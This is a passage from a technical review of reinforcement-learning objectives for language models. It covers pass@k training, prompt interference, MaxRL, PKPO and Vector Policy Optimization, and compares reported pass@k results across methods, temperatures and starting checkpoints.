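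Hard problems therefore count for more. At k = 10, the weight is 9.1 for a problem with p = 0.01, 3.9 for p = 0.1, 0.02 for p = 0.5 and 0.00000001 for p = 0.9. Ordinary training gives every problem a weight of 1, so pass@10 training gives a problem more weight than ordinary training only when p is below 0.23.

A high weight does not help with a problem that the model never solves, because ∇p is zero. ∇p equals p times the average gradient of the log-probability of a correct answer. The pass@k gradient is therefore that average multiplied by $kp(1-p)^{k-1}$, the chance that exactly one of k answers is correct. This factor is largest at p = 1/k. At k = 10, it is 0.39 for p = 0.1, but only 0.01 for both p = 0.5 and p = 0.001.

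For graded rewards, each threshold t has weight $kF(t)^{k-1}$, where F(t) is the chance that an answer earns at most t. This favours riskier behaviour, as Walder and Karkhanis illustrate with a model that outputs one number from a normal distribution with a trainable mean and a fixed standard deviation of 0.1. The reward is the square of the number if it lies between 0 and 1, and zero otherwise. As k grows, the best mean moves closer to 1, because more failures above 1 are acceptable if they increase the chance that at least one of the k numbers falls just below 1.

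Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, calculate where training would end if it reached the best possible result. They include a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting checkpoint. If the starting success rate is $p_0$, the final rate $p^*$ satisfies

$$k(1-p^*)^{k-1} = \beta\log\frac{p^*(1-p_0)}{p_0(1-p^*)}$$

The fraction on the right is the factor by which training multiplies the odds of success. This factor is the same on every problem for k = 1, but for larger k it is smaller on problems that the model ends up solving reliably. We can solve the equation for β = 0.5 and two problems that start at 0.5 and 0.05.

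| | Easier problem | Harder problem | Average pass@1 | Average pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Training for pass@1 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Training for pass@4 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.89 |

Each method is best on the score it optimizes. Matrenok and colleagues also prove that ordinary single-sample training reaches the pass@4 result if we adjust the penalty separately for each problem. In this example, the penalty would be 4.3 times as strong on the easier problem and 0.87 times as strong on the harder one. They use this equivalence to train for pass@k without scoring answers in groups of k.

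### When training for pass@k lowers pass@1

In the calculation above, training for pass@4 gives a lower pass@1 than ordinary training, but still higher than the starting checkpoint's. The calculation treats the problems separately. A real model uses the same parameters for all of them, so an update that helps with one problem can hurt another. Barakat and colleagues call this prompt interference, and they prove conditions under which it makes pass@k training reduce pass@1.

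They give each problem x an agreement score, $a(x) = \nabla p(x)\cdot\nabla J_1$. A positive score means that a small update to improve problem x also improves the benchmark's pass@1, and a negative score means that it reduces pass@1. With $w(x) = k(1-p(x))^{k-1}$ as the problem's weight, they show that

$$\nabla J_k\cdot\nabla J_1 = E[w(x)\,a(x)] = E[w(x)]\,\lVert\nabla J_1\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Cov}(w(x),a(x))$$

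If this quantity is negative, a small enough step along the pass@k gradient raises pass@k and lowers pass@1. The first term on the right cannot be negative, so a conflict requires the covariance to be negative and larger in magnitude than that term. For this to happen, the problems with high weights must tend to be those whose improvement hurts the rest. If no pair of problems interferes negatively, the two objectives cannot conflict at any k.

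The paper's smallest example has an easy and a hard problem that look almost the same to the model but need opposite answers. The model starts with success rates of about 0.86 and 0.10. At k = 10, the hard problem has a weight of 3.88, while the easy one has a weight of about 0.0000002. One large step along the pass@10 gradient raises pass@10 from 0.83 to 0.95 and lowers pass@1 from 0.48 to 0.46. The model gets worse at the easy problem, but its chance of solving that problem within ten attempts barely falls.

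A larger k can create a conflict that a smaller k does not. Suppose a fraction q of problems have agreement scores of −m or lower, and the model solves each of these with probability at most ε. Suppose it solves every other problem with probability at least δ, where δ is greater than ε. If no agreement score exceeds G² in size, a conflict is certain when

$$k > 1+\frac{\log\dfrac{(1-q)G^2}{qm}}{\log\dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{1-\delta}}$$

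For q = 0.1, G²/m = 100, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.5, this condition guarantees a conflict from k = 12 onward. It is sufficient but not necessary, and it assumes that the interfering problems are all harder than the rest, which the covariance formula does not require.

Barakat and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model for pass@8 in five independent runs. After 500 steps, average pass@8 on 500 unseen problems had risen from 83.8% to 85.5%, while pass@1 had fallen from 70.1% to 67.7%. The cosine of the angle between the pass@1 and pass@8 gradients, which is negative when they conflict, went from 0.03 to −0.25. These results fit the theory, but the theorem describes only one step from a given model, and the experiment used one small model and one value of k.

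By contrast, *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that training for pass@k did not reduce pass@1 and sometimes improved it. The theorem allows both outcomes, because whether pass@1 rises or falls depends on how the problems interact in a particular model. The same objective can therefore have different effects on two benchmarks with the same average pass@1.

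### Maximum likelihood as a mixture of pass@k objectives

Instead of maximising the average success rate, we could maximise the average of log p, which is the usual maximum-likelihood objective when a model learns from labelled examples. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects this objective to pass@k through the standard series for the logarithm:

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

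Since $(1-p)^k$ is 1 − pass@k, taking gradients gives

$$\nabla\log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k$$

Maximum likelihood therefore combines the pass@k objectives for every k, with weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. The paper's method, MaxRL, keeps the first T terms, which gives each problem the weight

$$\sum_{k=1}^{T}(1-p)^{k-1} = \frac{1-(1-p)^T}{p}$$

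This is the problem's pass@T divided by its pass@1. The table compares it with the weights under other objectives.

| Objective | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| pass@10 | 9.1 | 3.9 | 0.02 | 0.00000001 |
| GRPO | 10.1 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| MaxRL, T = 16 | 14.9 | 8.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Maximum likelihood | 100 | 10 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

MaxRL gives more weight to hard problems, but its weight never falls below 1, so unlike pass@10 it still rewards improvement on easy ones. GRPO's weight is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. MaxRL can also suffer from prompt interference, since the same covariance argument applies to any set of weights.

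The method requires only a small change to the usual calculation. Suppose we sample N answers and K of them are correct. The ordinary estimate adds up the log-probability gradients of the correct answers and divides by N. MaxRL divides by K instead, and uses zero if K = 0. To see why this works, note that the average gradient of a correct answer is ∇p/p, and that we get at least one correct answer with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. The expected value of the estimate is the product of the two:

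$$\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}\,\nabla p$$

This is exactly the MaxRL gradient with T = N. Sampling more answers in ordinary training only reduces noise, whereas in MaxRL it also brings the objective closer to maximum likelihood. The practical version subtracts the average log-probability gradient of all N answers to reduce noise, but skips the subtraction when every answer is wrong. Skipping it changes the objective slightly, to T = N − 1. The derivation covers only right-or-wrong rewards.

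### Turning the estimator into a reward for each answer

Policy-gradient methods multiply the log-probability gradient of each answer by a reward. The simplest way to train for the best of k is to sample k answers and give all of them the highest reward in the group. The drawback is that a bad answer gets full credit when it is in the same group as a good one, which Zhang and colleagues call "hitchhiking".

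Walder and Karkhanis reduce this noise by averaging over all subsets of a larger pool. In their method, Pass-at-k Policy Optimization (PKPO), answer i gets the reward

$$s_i = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}}\sum_{S\ni i}\max_{j\in S} r_j$$

where the sum covers every subset of size k that contains answer i. Multiplying each $s_i$ by the answer's log-probability gradient and adding the results gives an unbiased estimate of the best-of-k gradient. For right-or-wrong tasks, a correct answer gets k/n, and a wrong one gets k/n times the estimated pass@(k − 1) of the other answers. A wrong answer therefore still gets some credit for the company it keeps.

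We can remove this credit by subtracting a baseline, a quantity that does not depend on answer i. This leaves the average gradient unchanged but can reduce the variance of the gradient estimates. Walder and Karkhanis's preferred version subtracts the best reward among the other k − 1 answers in each subset, so an answer gets credit only for how much it improves on them.

Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* that this improvement is never negative. Training therefore raises the probability of some sampled answers without directly lowering any others, which adds noise. To address this, they recalculate the other answers' improvements with answer i removed from the pool, and subtract the average of these from answer i's improvement. Leaving answer i in the pool would introduce a bias, because the other answers' improvements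 would depend partly on comparisons with it. The resulting value for answer i is the average best-of-k reward over groups that contain it, minus the average over groups that do not. These values add up to zero in every pool.

The following table shows the calculation for five answers and k = 2. The ordinary signal is each reward minus the average of the other four rewards.

| Reward | Ordinary signal | Average best of pairs with this answer | Average improvement on the other answer | Final signal |
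|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.450 | 0.550 | 0 | −0.200 |
| 0.2 | −0.325 | 0.550 | 0.025 | −0.200 |
| 0.4 | −0.075 | 0.600 | 0.125 | −0.117 |
| 0.7 | 0.300 | 0.750 | 0.350 | 0.133 |
| 0.9 | 0.550 | 0.900 | 0.550 | 0.383 |

Compared with the best answer, the answer with reward 0.7 is reinforced more than half as strongly in ordinary training and about a third as strongly in best-of-2 training. Best-of-2 training also gives the two worst answers the same signal, because neither affects the best reward when paired with a better answer, and when they are paired with each other the best reward is 0.2 for both.

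Takashiro and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model three times with each method at k = 2 and found that the final signal reduced an approximate measure of gradient variance by 77.4% compared with PKPO. Their method needs a pool of at least k + 1 answers and produces no signal on problems that the model already solves often enough. For example, if five of eight answers are correct and k = 4, every group of four contains a correct answer, so all eight signals are zero. GRPO would still train the model to solve that problem more reliably.

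*The Best of N Worlds* (Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) derives the same rewards $s_i$ in another way. Takashiro and colleagues show that subtracting the pool's average from these rewards gives the final signal multiplied by $k(n-k)/n^2$, which is 0.24 in the table. The simpler calculation therefore changes the size of the training step but not its direction.

Bagirov and colleagues also adapt the method to answers sampled from a slightly older version of the model, which many training systems reuse to save time. An exact correction divides each answer's new probability by its old one, then multiplies each subset's highest reward by the k ratios for its answers. Doing this for every subset takes too much computation, so they replace the product of the ratios with 1 plus the sum of the ratios' differences from 1. The approximation works best when the model has changed little. If eight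 answers have each become 10% more likely, the exact factor is 2.14 and the approximate one is 1.8.

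## Controlled experiments that compare training methods at several values of k

In theory, two training methods can change rank as k grows. To test whether this happens in practice, researchers train copies of one starting checkpoint on the same data with different methods, sample a pool of answers from each model, and compute the scores for several values of k. In some of these experiments, the ranking changes at a small k. In others, one method leads at every k tested.

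### How Vector Policy Optimization works

Many rewards are made up of parts. A program, for example, passes or fails each of its tests. GRPO combines the parts into one number with fixed weights. In Vector Policy Optimization (VPO), Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues draw the weights at random, find the best answer in a chain of three under each set of weights, and average the results:

$$R(S) = E_w\left[\max_{y\in S}\, w\cdot r(y)\right]$$

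Here S is the set of three answers, r(y) lists the partial rewards of answer y, and w is drawn uniformly from all lists of non-negative weights that add up to 1. The implementation draws 100 lists of weights per prompt and gives every token in a chain the same credit.

Suppose a reward has two parts, and the model could write answer A with rewards (1, 0), B with (0, 1) or C with (0.6, 0.6). With equal weights, C scores 0.6 and the others score 0.5, so GRPO pushes the model towards C. With random weights, the best score in a set averages 0.6 for three copies of C, 0.75 for A and B, and 0.76 for all three answers. VPO therefore trains the model to write all three.

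If the final score uses equal weights, however, the best of A, B and C is still C. A perfectly trained VPO model could only match a perfectly trained GRPO model on the score that GRPO optimizes. Any advantage must arise because real models can't predict which of their answers will score best. The researchers also suggest that GRPO drops some strategies before the model has learned to carry them out well.

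### Results on MuSiQue and Maze

The main experiments compare VPO with five other methods on four tasks. One task, MuSiQue, consists of questions that require two to four facts from a set of 20 paragraphs. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 19,938 questions and tested it on 300 others. The reward has four parts for citing the right paragraphs and a fifth for the answer, which is weighted three times as much as each of the others.

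In Maze, Qwen3-4B writes a route through a 9 × 9 grid. The route earns credit for reaching the exit, collecting gold, collecting diamonds and avoiding lava, but scores zero if it misses the exit. No route can visit both the gold corner and the diamond corner within the step limit. Training used 1,000 mazes and testing used 100.

The table gives best-of-k scores from pools of 30 answers at temperature 0.7, using the same weights that GRPO trained on. Max@k, the method of Bagirov and colleagues, here trains for the best of four answers. In Multi-RLVR, as in VPO, the model writes chains of three answers, but Multi-RLVR adds up their ordinary rewards.

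| Method | MuSiQue, k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 30 | Maze, k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 0.310 | 0.339 | 0.373 | 0.423 | 0.341 | 0.457 | 0.596 | 0.714 |
| GRPO | 0.711 | 0.716 | 0.721 | 0.728 | 0.432 | 0.432 | 0.432 | 0.432 |
| MaxRL | 0.751 | 0.757 | 0.765 | 0.776 | 0.414 | 0.426 | 0.441 | 0.464 |
| Max@k | 0.757 | 0.768 | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.526 | 0.552 | 0.568 | 0.577 |
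| Multi-RLVR | 0.599 | 0.616 | 0.627 | 0.633 | 0.420 | 0.430 | 0.435 | 0.436 |
| VPO | 0.742 | 0.780 | 0.809 | 0.832 | 0.512 | 0.564 | 0.591 | 0.593 |

VPO overtakes Max@k between k = 3 and k = 5 on both tasks. It is already ahead of GRPO at k = 3, but GRPO had the higher single-sample score (k = 1) in a separate pair of MuSiQue runs, 0.735 to VPO's 0.663.

On Maze, GRPO scores 0.432 at every k because its 30 answers to a maze almost always earn the same rewards. The starting checkpoint overtakes GRPO by k = 5 and every trained model by k = 10. Its lead over VPO is too small to mean much at k = 10, but grows to 12 points at k = 30. Someone who can make 30 attempts per maze and recognise the best one would therefore do better with the starting checkpoint than with any of the trained models. This is easy to miss because the paper's tables highlight the best scores among trained models only.

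The results on the other two tasks are closer. On ToolRL, which tests whether a model calls software functions correctly, GRPO scores 0.921 and VPO 0.897 at k = 3, but at k = 5 VPO is ahead, with 0.934 to GRPO's 0.923. At k = 30, Max@k scores 0.954 and VPO 0.952. On EUREQA, where the model must identify five unnamed people, places or things from the relations between them, all the trained models score between 0.206 and 0.216 at k = 3. At k = 30, VPO scores 0.279 and GRPO 0.236.

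The crossover also depends on whether the calculation keeps VPO's chains whole. In the table, which ignores chains, Max@k leads VPO on Maze at k = 3. When the researchers kept each chain whole, VPO led all the trained models from k = 2 onward. This suggests that three answers from one chain complement each other better than three answers picked from different chains.

### Which part of the method helps

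VPO combines chains of answers with random weights. Multi-RLVR uses only the chains, and another variant uses only the random weights, giving GRPO a different set for each training prompt. On Maze, neither change helps much by itself. At k = 30, the variants score 0.436 and 0.432, compared with 0.593 for VPO. On EUREQA, most of the improvement comes from the chains, since Multi-RLVR reaches 0.267 without random weights.

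VPO also gets more feedback, because the grader scores three answers in every output. To check whether this explains the difference, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues trained GRPO on MuSiQue with 24 outputs per question instead of 8. In this set of runs, GRPO's best-of-3 score rose from 0.741 to 0.763, compared with 0.779 for VPO. The extra feedback closed more than half of the gap at k = 3. They did not report the same test at larger k, where VPO's lead is greater.

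The main tables use one training run per method and task, but the side experiments repeated some of the MuSiQue training, which gives a rough idea of the noise. GRPO's best-of-3 scores were 0.711 and 0.741, and VPO's were 0.742, 0.764 and 0.779. At best-of-30, GRPO scored 0.728 and 0.767, and VPO scored 0.832, 0.847 and 0.860. Two runs of the same method can differ by three or four points. VPO's lead over GRPO at k = 30 is larger than that, but Max@k's 1.5-point lead over VPO at k = 3 could easily be noise.

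### Code and evolutionary search

For the LiveCodeBench comparison, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with GRPO and separately with VPO, each for one pass through 24,269 programming problems. GRPO scored higher at pass@1, and VPO scored higher at larger k. They then tested both models in OpenEvolve, an evolutionary search program that prompts a model for new candidate programs, runs them on the tests, and includes the results in later prompts.

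They first sampled 30 programs per problem from each model and picked the 50 hardest problems, which neither model had solved. The search ran for 200 rounds of three programs each, or about 600 programs per problem. GRPO stopped improving early, but VPO kept finding new solutions throughout, including to problems that GRPO never solved.

Each candidate in this search depends on the results of earlier ones, so the result is not a best-of-k score and the unbiased estimator does not apply. Measuring the noise would require repeating whole searches. The comparison covers only the 32 problems on which both searches finished all 200 rounds, and VPO already had an advantage on these. In the ordinary evaluation with 30 samples, its best programs passed 44% of the tests on average, compared with 26% for GRPO's.

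### A case where the new method does not win

UltraFeedback is a collection of chat prompts. The reward model ArmoRM scores each reply to these prompts on five qualities, including honesty and helpfulness. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and tested it on 200 prompts, using ArmoRM's overall score.

| Method | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 0.700 | 0.724 | 0.730 | 0.741 |
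| GRPO | 0.741 | 0.762 | 0.768 | 0.779 |
| Multi-RLVR | 0.730 | 0.763 | 0.770 | 0.780 |
| VPO | 0.700 | 0.755 | 0.763 | 0.776 |

VPO gains the most between k = 1 and k = 50, but only because its single-sample score is so low, no better than the starting checkpoint's. Its score stays below GRPO's throughout this range. The gain from extra samples is therefore a poor measure of a method's quality, and we should compare the scores themselves.

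Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues attribute the result to the high correlation among ArmoRM's five scores, which averages 0.95 across VPO's answers. When the scores rise and fall together, changing their weights rarely changes which answer is best, so VPO has little to diversify. The correlation is only a rough guide to whether VPO helps, though, since it is also high on ToolRL (0.86), where VPO still beats GRPO by 2.7 points at k = 16.

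### Training directly for the best of k

VPO optimizes the best-of-k score indirectly. With PKPO, Walder and Karkhanis train for a chosen k, which makes a cleaner experiment because they can change only k. They trained Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B with 16 answers per prompt and three random seeds. They used the MATH benchmark for mathematics. For code, they trained on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, and tested on HumanEval. The table shows Gemma's results on code, in percent.

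| Trained for | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@4 | pass@8 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 37.7 | 42.0 | 48.2 | 55.1 | 61.0 |
| k = 2 | 36.8 | 46.6 | 52.7 | 59.7 | 65.9 |
| k = 4 | 36.5 | 45.0 | 57.1 | 63.6 | 69.5 |
| k = 8 | 35.8 | 44.4 | 55.1 | 65.6 | 71.9 |

At k = 1, 2, 4 and 8, the best model is the one trained for that k. The same holds for Gemma on mathematics and for Llama on both tasks. Across the four cases, training for k = 8 instead of k = 1 lowered pass@1 by 1.6 to 3.8 points and raised pass@8 by 3.6 to 10.5 points. On average, the model trained for k = 8 was already ahead of the one trained for k = 1 at pass@2.

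However, some of the Llama results cannot come from a single set of answers. An extra attempt helps only if all the earlier ones fail, so each attempt can add no more to pass@k than the one before. For the Llama model trained for k = 1 on code, the second attempt adds 0.07 points, while the third and fourth together add 1.77. The scores for different k must come from different samples or training stages, or contain an error. The overall pattern also appears in Gemma's results, so it doesn't depend on these rows.

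A larger training k is not always better, even when k is large at test time. An earlier method, which always trains for the best of the whole pool, scored 66.4% at pass@16 on Gemma's code test, compared with 71.9% for PKPO with k = 8. When k equals the pool size, there is only one subset of that size, so the training signal is much noisier.

The trade-off between pass@1 and pass@k can also disappear. On the easy public subset of ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles with coloured grids, ordinary training made little progress. Gemma reached a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@16 of 8%, compared with 27% and 45% when trained for k = 8. Llama showed the same pattern. During ordinary training, Gemma found a correct answer to only 12% of the training puzzles, compared with 84% when trained for k = 8. When a model rarely succeeds, the extra weight that pass@k training gives to hard problems can help the model learn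 to solve them, which also raises pass@1.

Walder and Karkhanis also changed k during training, training for k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switching to k = 1. The resulting model matched ordinary training at pass@1 and beat it at every larger k they tested. Improving pass@k therefore does not have to lower pass@1.

### A method that leads at every k

MaxRL, which gives more weight to hard problems without neglecting easy ones, also did not swap ranks with GRPO as k increased. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* compares the two methods on Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The models trained with each method for 1,000 steps on about 50,000 maths problems, with 16 answers per problem. On all four maths benchmarks in the main comparison, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO at pass@1 and beat it at larger k. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, MaxRL was 2.3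 to 19.2 times as sample-efficient as GRPO.

MaxRL's advantage was also large in a smaller test with a 3-million-parameter model and a million 17 × 17 mazes. At every k tested, MaxRL with 16 answers per training maze did better than GRPO with 128.

A third experiment shows that the ranking can depend on when training stops. The researchers trained a 360-million-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, for up to 50 epochs (passes through the training data). GRPO reached its best pass@1 after about 10 epochs. MaxRL learned more slowly, but it overtook GRPO at about 30 epochs and kept improving until the end. A comparison that stopped after 10 epochs would have ranked GRPO higher at pass@1.

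MaxRL does less well in the experiments of Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues. It beats GRPO on MuSiQue, but on ToolRL it scores 0.779 at k = 3 and 0.846 at k = 30, while GRPO scores 0.921 and 0.925. The most likely reason is that MaxRL was derived for right-or-wrong rewards, and these tasks give partial credit. A method that leads at every k on one type of task may therefore not lead on another.

### GRPO and fine-tuning on the model's own answers

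Rath and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the shortest correct answer among the eight it writes for each problem. They trained with both methods on the same 1,500 GSM8K problems, choosing ones where the starting checkpoint got between one and seven of eight answers right. They tested each model on 100 other GSM8K problems, with a pool of 32 answers per problem.

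GRPO led fine-tuning at pass@1, 0.634 to 0.571, but the gap had nearly closed by k = 8. At k = 32, fine-tuning led by 0.003, which is far too little to count as a crossover.

The variety of the answers changed in opposite directions. The table shows the average change in entropy during training. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options, so higher entropy means more varied answers.

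| Measure | GRPO | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the next token | −0.055 | +0.028 |
| Entropy of the final answer | −0.164 | +0.091 |
| Different final answers per problem | −1.30 | +0.56 |

The difference was in the same direction for all three seeds of each method. But a GSM8K problem has only one correct answer, so a more accurate model automatically gives fewer different final answers. To allow for this, Rath and colleagues drew four wrong answers per problem from each model and measured the share that were different. It was 0.873 for GRPO and 0.898 for fine-tuning, a much smaller gap, so most of the difference in the number of final answers comes from accuracy. The wording of the correct solutions is better evidence of a difference in variety. It was about 14% less varied for GRPO, even after the researchers cut all solutions to the same length.

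On GSM8K, GRPO raised pass@1 by about five points over the starting checkpoint, while fine-tuning lowered it by one or two. On 100 harder problems from MATH-500, GRPO beat fine-tuning at pass@1 and pass@2, but the starting checkpoint had the highest average score at every k. Fine-tuning was clearly worse than the starting checkpoint up to k = 4, by 3 to 3.5 points. GRPO's deficit grew from 0.7 points at k = 1 to 3.7 at k = 16 but was never statistically clear.

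### Partial credit and pass-or-fail rewards

The choice of reward can affect the ranking even when the training algorithm stays the same. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on either a pass-or-fail reward or the share of tests passed. They used 3,521 training problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCode and tested on 403 others, with 16 answers per problem and a temperature of 1. Some runs used RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average of the others but, unlike GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation. The scores are in percent.

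| Model and algorithm | pass@1, pass-or-fail | pass@1, share of tests | pass@16, pass-or-fail | pass@16, share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

The two methods swap rank only in the first row, where the lead at pass@1 is just 0.3 points. In the other three rows, the pass-or-fail reward leads on average at both values of k, by about two points at pass@16.

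The difference in the first row comes from only 23 test problems. Both models solved 216 problems at least once in 16 attempts, while 15 were solved only by the pass-or-fail model and 8 only by the other model. If each of those 23 problems were equally likely to favour either model, a split at least this uneven would occur about 21% of the time. The result is more convincing because all four rows show a difference in the same direction, but they use the same test problems, and two of them use the same starting checkpoint.

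Partial credit doesn't help, even though it gives the model something to learn from when every program fails. Li and colleagues found that the share of tests passed is a poor guide to how close a program is to being correct. In one example, a program with an unsuitable method passed 84% of the tests before it became too slow, so it scored higher than a more promising program with a logical error. They had another model, DeepSeek-R1, sort failed programs into those that needed a small fix and those with the wrong approach. In 116 of the 318 problems with both kinds (36%), the top program with the wrong approach scored higher than the top program that needed a small fix. This share stayed between 29% and 37% with other instructions and a second judge.

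In the LiveCodeBench comparison with VPO, the GRPO model's reward was the share of tests passed. A GRPO model trained on pass-or-fail rewards might have had a higher pass@k at large k, and VPO might then have overtaken it at a larger k or by a smaller margin.

### Fine-tuning for too long before reinforcement learning

Developers often fine-tune a model on example solutions, then apply reinforcement learning to the fine-tuned version with the highest pass@1. Aphale and Liu (2026) tested this practice in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems for between 1 and 5.8 epochs, then gave each version the same 400 steps of GRPO. They repeated this with three seeds and tested on 40 problems from HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests per problem.

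| Epochs of fine-tuning | pass@1 before GRPO | pass@10 before GRPO | pass@10 after GRPO | Highest pass@10 during GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.151 | 0.663 | 0.597 | 0.806 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.660 | 0.643 | 0.750 |
| 2.9 | 0.159 | 0.655 | 0.594 | 0.671 |
| 3.8 | 0.173 | 0.675 | 0.566 | 0.608 |
| 5.8 | 0.187 | 0.700 | 0.553 | 0.481 |

The version with the most fine-tuning (5.8 epochs) had the highest pass@1 and pass@10 before GRPO, but the lowest pass@10 afterwards. Choosing a version by either score before GRPO would therefore have been a mistake, because neither score predicted how well a model would respond to further training.

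The size of the effect is uncertain. The last column comes from evaluations during training, with pools of 20, and shows a 32-point gap between the first and last versions. The other columns come from pools of 128, and the gap after GRPO is only 4 points. A larger pool makes the estimate less noisy but doesn't change its average. Picking the highest of several evaluations inflates the last column, but that can't explain why the 5.8-epoch version scores higher after training than at its supposed peak, so the two evaluations must differ in some other way. The 5.8-epoch version did worst in both.

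Aphale and Liu explain the result by how GRPO learns. If all the answers in a group get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. With groups of eight and a success rate of p, this happens with probability

$$(1-p)^8 + p^8$$

which exceeds one half when p is below 0.083. In one run, the 5.8-epoch version's pass@1 fell to 0.020 after 200 steps of GRPO. At that rate, 85% of groups would provide no signal. This calculation treats all problems as equally hard. If some are harder than others, even more groups are useless, because the formula curves upward in p.

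The same experiment with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which has a higher success rate, supports this explanation. Its pass@1 before GRPO was between 0.351 and 0.413, far above the threshold. After GRPO, the four versions tested had similar pass@10 scores, between 0.841 and 0.884, and they ranked in the same order as before GRPO.

Entropy alone is not enough to spot fine-tuned models that have become too repetitive for GRPO, although the researchers suggest using it for this purpose. When they trained the 5.8-epoch version with label smoothing, which spreads some probability over all tokens, its pass@1 before GRPO rose to 0.600, but its pass@10 during GRPO never exceeded 0.214. They ran this test with only one seed.

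### Sampling temperature

A method that makes answers more alike may do badly at large k only because the evaluation uses too low a temperature. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for Codex was higher for pass@100 than for pass@1. If the best temperature also differs between training methods, comparing them at a single temperature can favour one of them.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested this by sampling from new GRPO and VPO models at four temperatures. The table shows best-of-30 scores.

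| Temperature | GRPO on MuSiQue | VPO on MuSiQue | GRPO on EUREQA | VPO on EUREQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.767 | 0.847 | 0.251 | 0.285 |
| 1.0 | 0.774 | 0.851 | 0.262 | 0.291 |
| 1.2 | 0.781 | 0.859 | 0.270 | 0.289 |
| 1.5 | 0.788 | 0.865 | 0.273 | 0.287 |

On MuSiQue, temperature explains little of the difference between GRPO and VPO. GRPO at its best temperature scores 5.9 points below VPO at its worst. GRPO's single-sample (k = 1) score was 0.735 at both the lowest and the highest temperature.

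A higher temperature can add little variety to a model's answers once training has made the model nearly certain. If one token has a probability of 99.9% and another has the remaining 0.1%, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 lowers the first probability only to 99.0%. In the original MuSiQue runs, the GRPO-trained model's 30 answers to a question earned 1.33 different combinations of partial rewards on average, compared with 4.04 for the starting checkpoint and 3.33 for the VPO-trained model.

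On EUREQA, temperature matters more. VPO's lead falls from 3.4 points at T = 0.7 to 1.4 points at T = 1.5, which is less than the 1.8-point standard deviation the paper gives for VPO's score. When each method uses its best temperature, the lead is 1.8 points, about half the lead at T = 0.7. GRPO's score was still rising at the highest temperature tested.

The sweep covers only two methods and two tasks, so we don't know how temperature would affect the comparison between VPO and Max@k, whose scores are close. The comparisons by Rath and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Aphale and Liu all sample at a temperature of 1. Their rankings are fair at that setting, but a different temperature might change the order. It would be better to choose a temperature for each method and each k on one set of problems and report the scores on another. Choosing the temperature on the test problems would favour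 settings that scored well there by chance.

### What the experiments can attribute to the training method

The PKPO experiments give the strongest evidence that the training objective itself can change the ranking, because they change only the k in the objective, repeat each run with three seeds, and show the same pattern with two models and two tasks.

The other comparisons change more than one thing at a time. GRPO and rejection-sampling fine-tuning differ in how they update the model, in whether wrong answers affect training, and in whether they favour short solutions. Rath and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their results how much each difference contributes. For example, the fine-tuned model's lower pass@1 might come from imitating the shortest solution, and a version that imitated a random correct solution might do better.

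Even a controlled comparison describes the methods only under the conditions tested. In the VPO experiments, Max@k was trained for k = 4 but tested at values up to k = 30. The PKPO results suggest that a larger training k would have improved its performance at k = 30, at least until the training signal became too noisy. Training Max@k for k = 6, still with eight answers per prompt, might therefore have narrowed VPO's lead at k = 30.

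## Comparisons of trained models with the models they started from

RLVR usually raises pass@1. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets a model solve problems it could not solve before training, or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. To find out, they draw large pools of samples from the trained model and its starting checkpoint and compare the two at large k. On Maze, the starting checkpoint overtook every trained model by k = 10, and the best-known study reports the same pattern in mathematics, code and visual reasoning.

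### Where base models overtake trained ones

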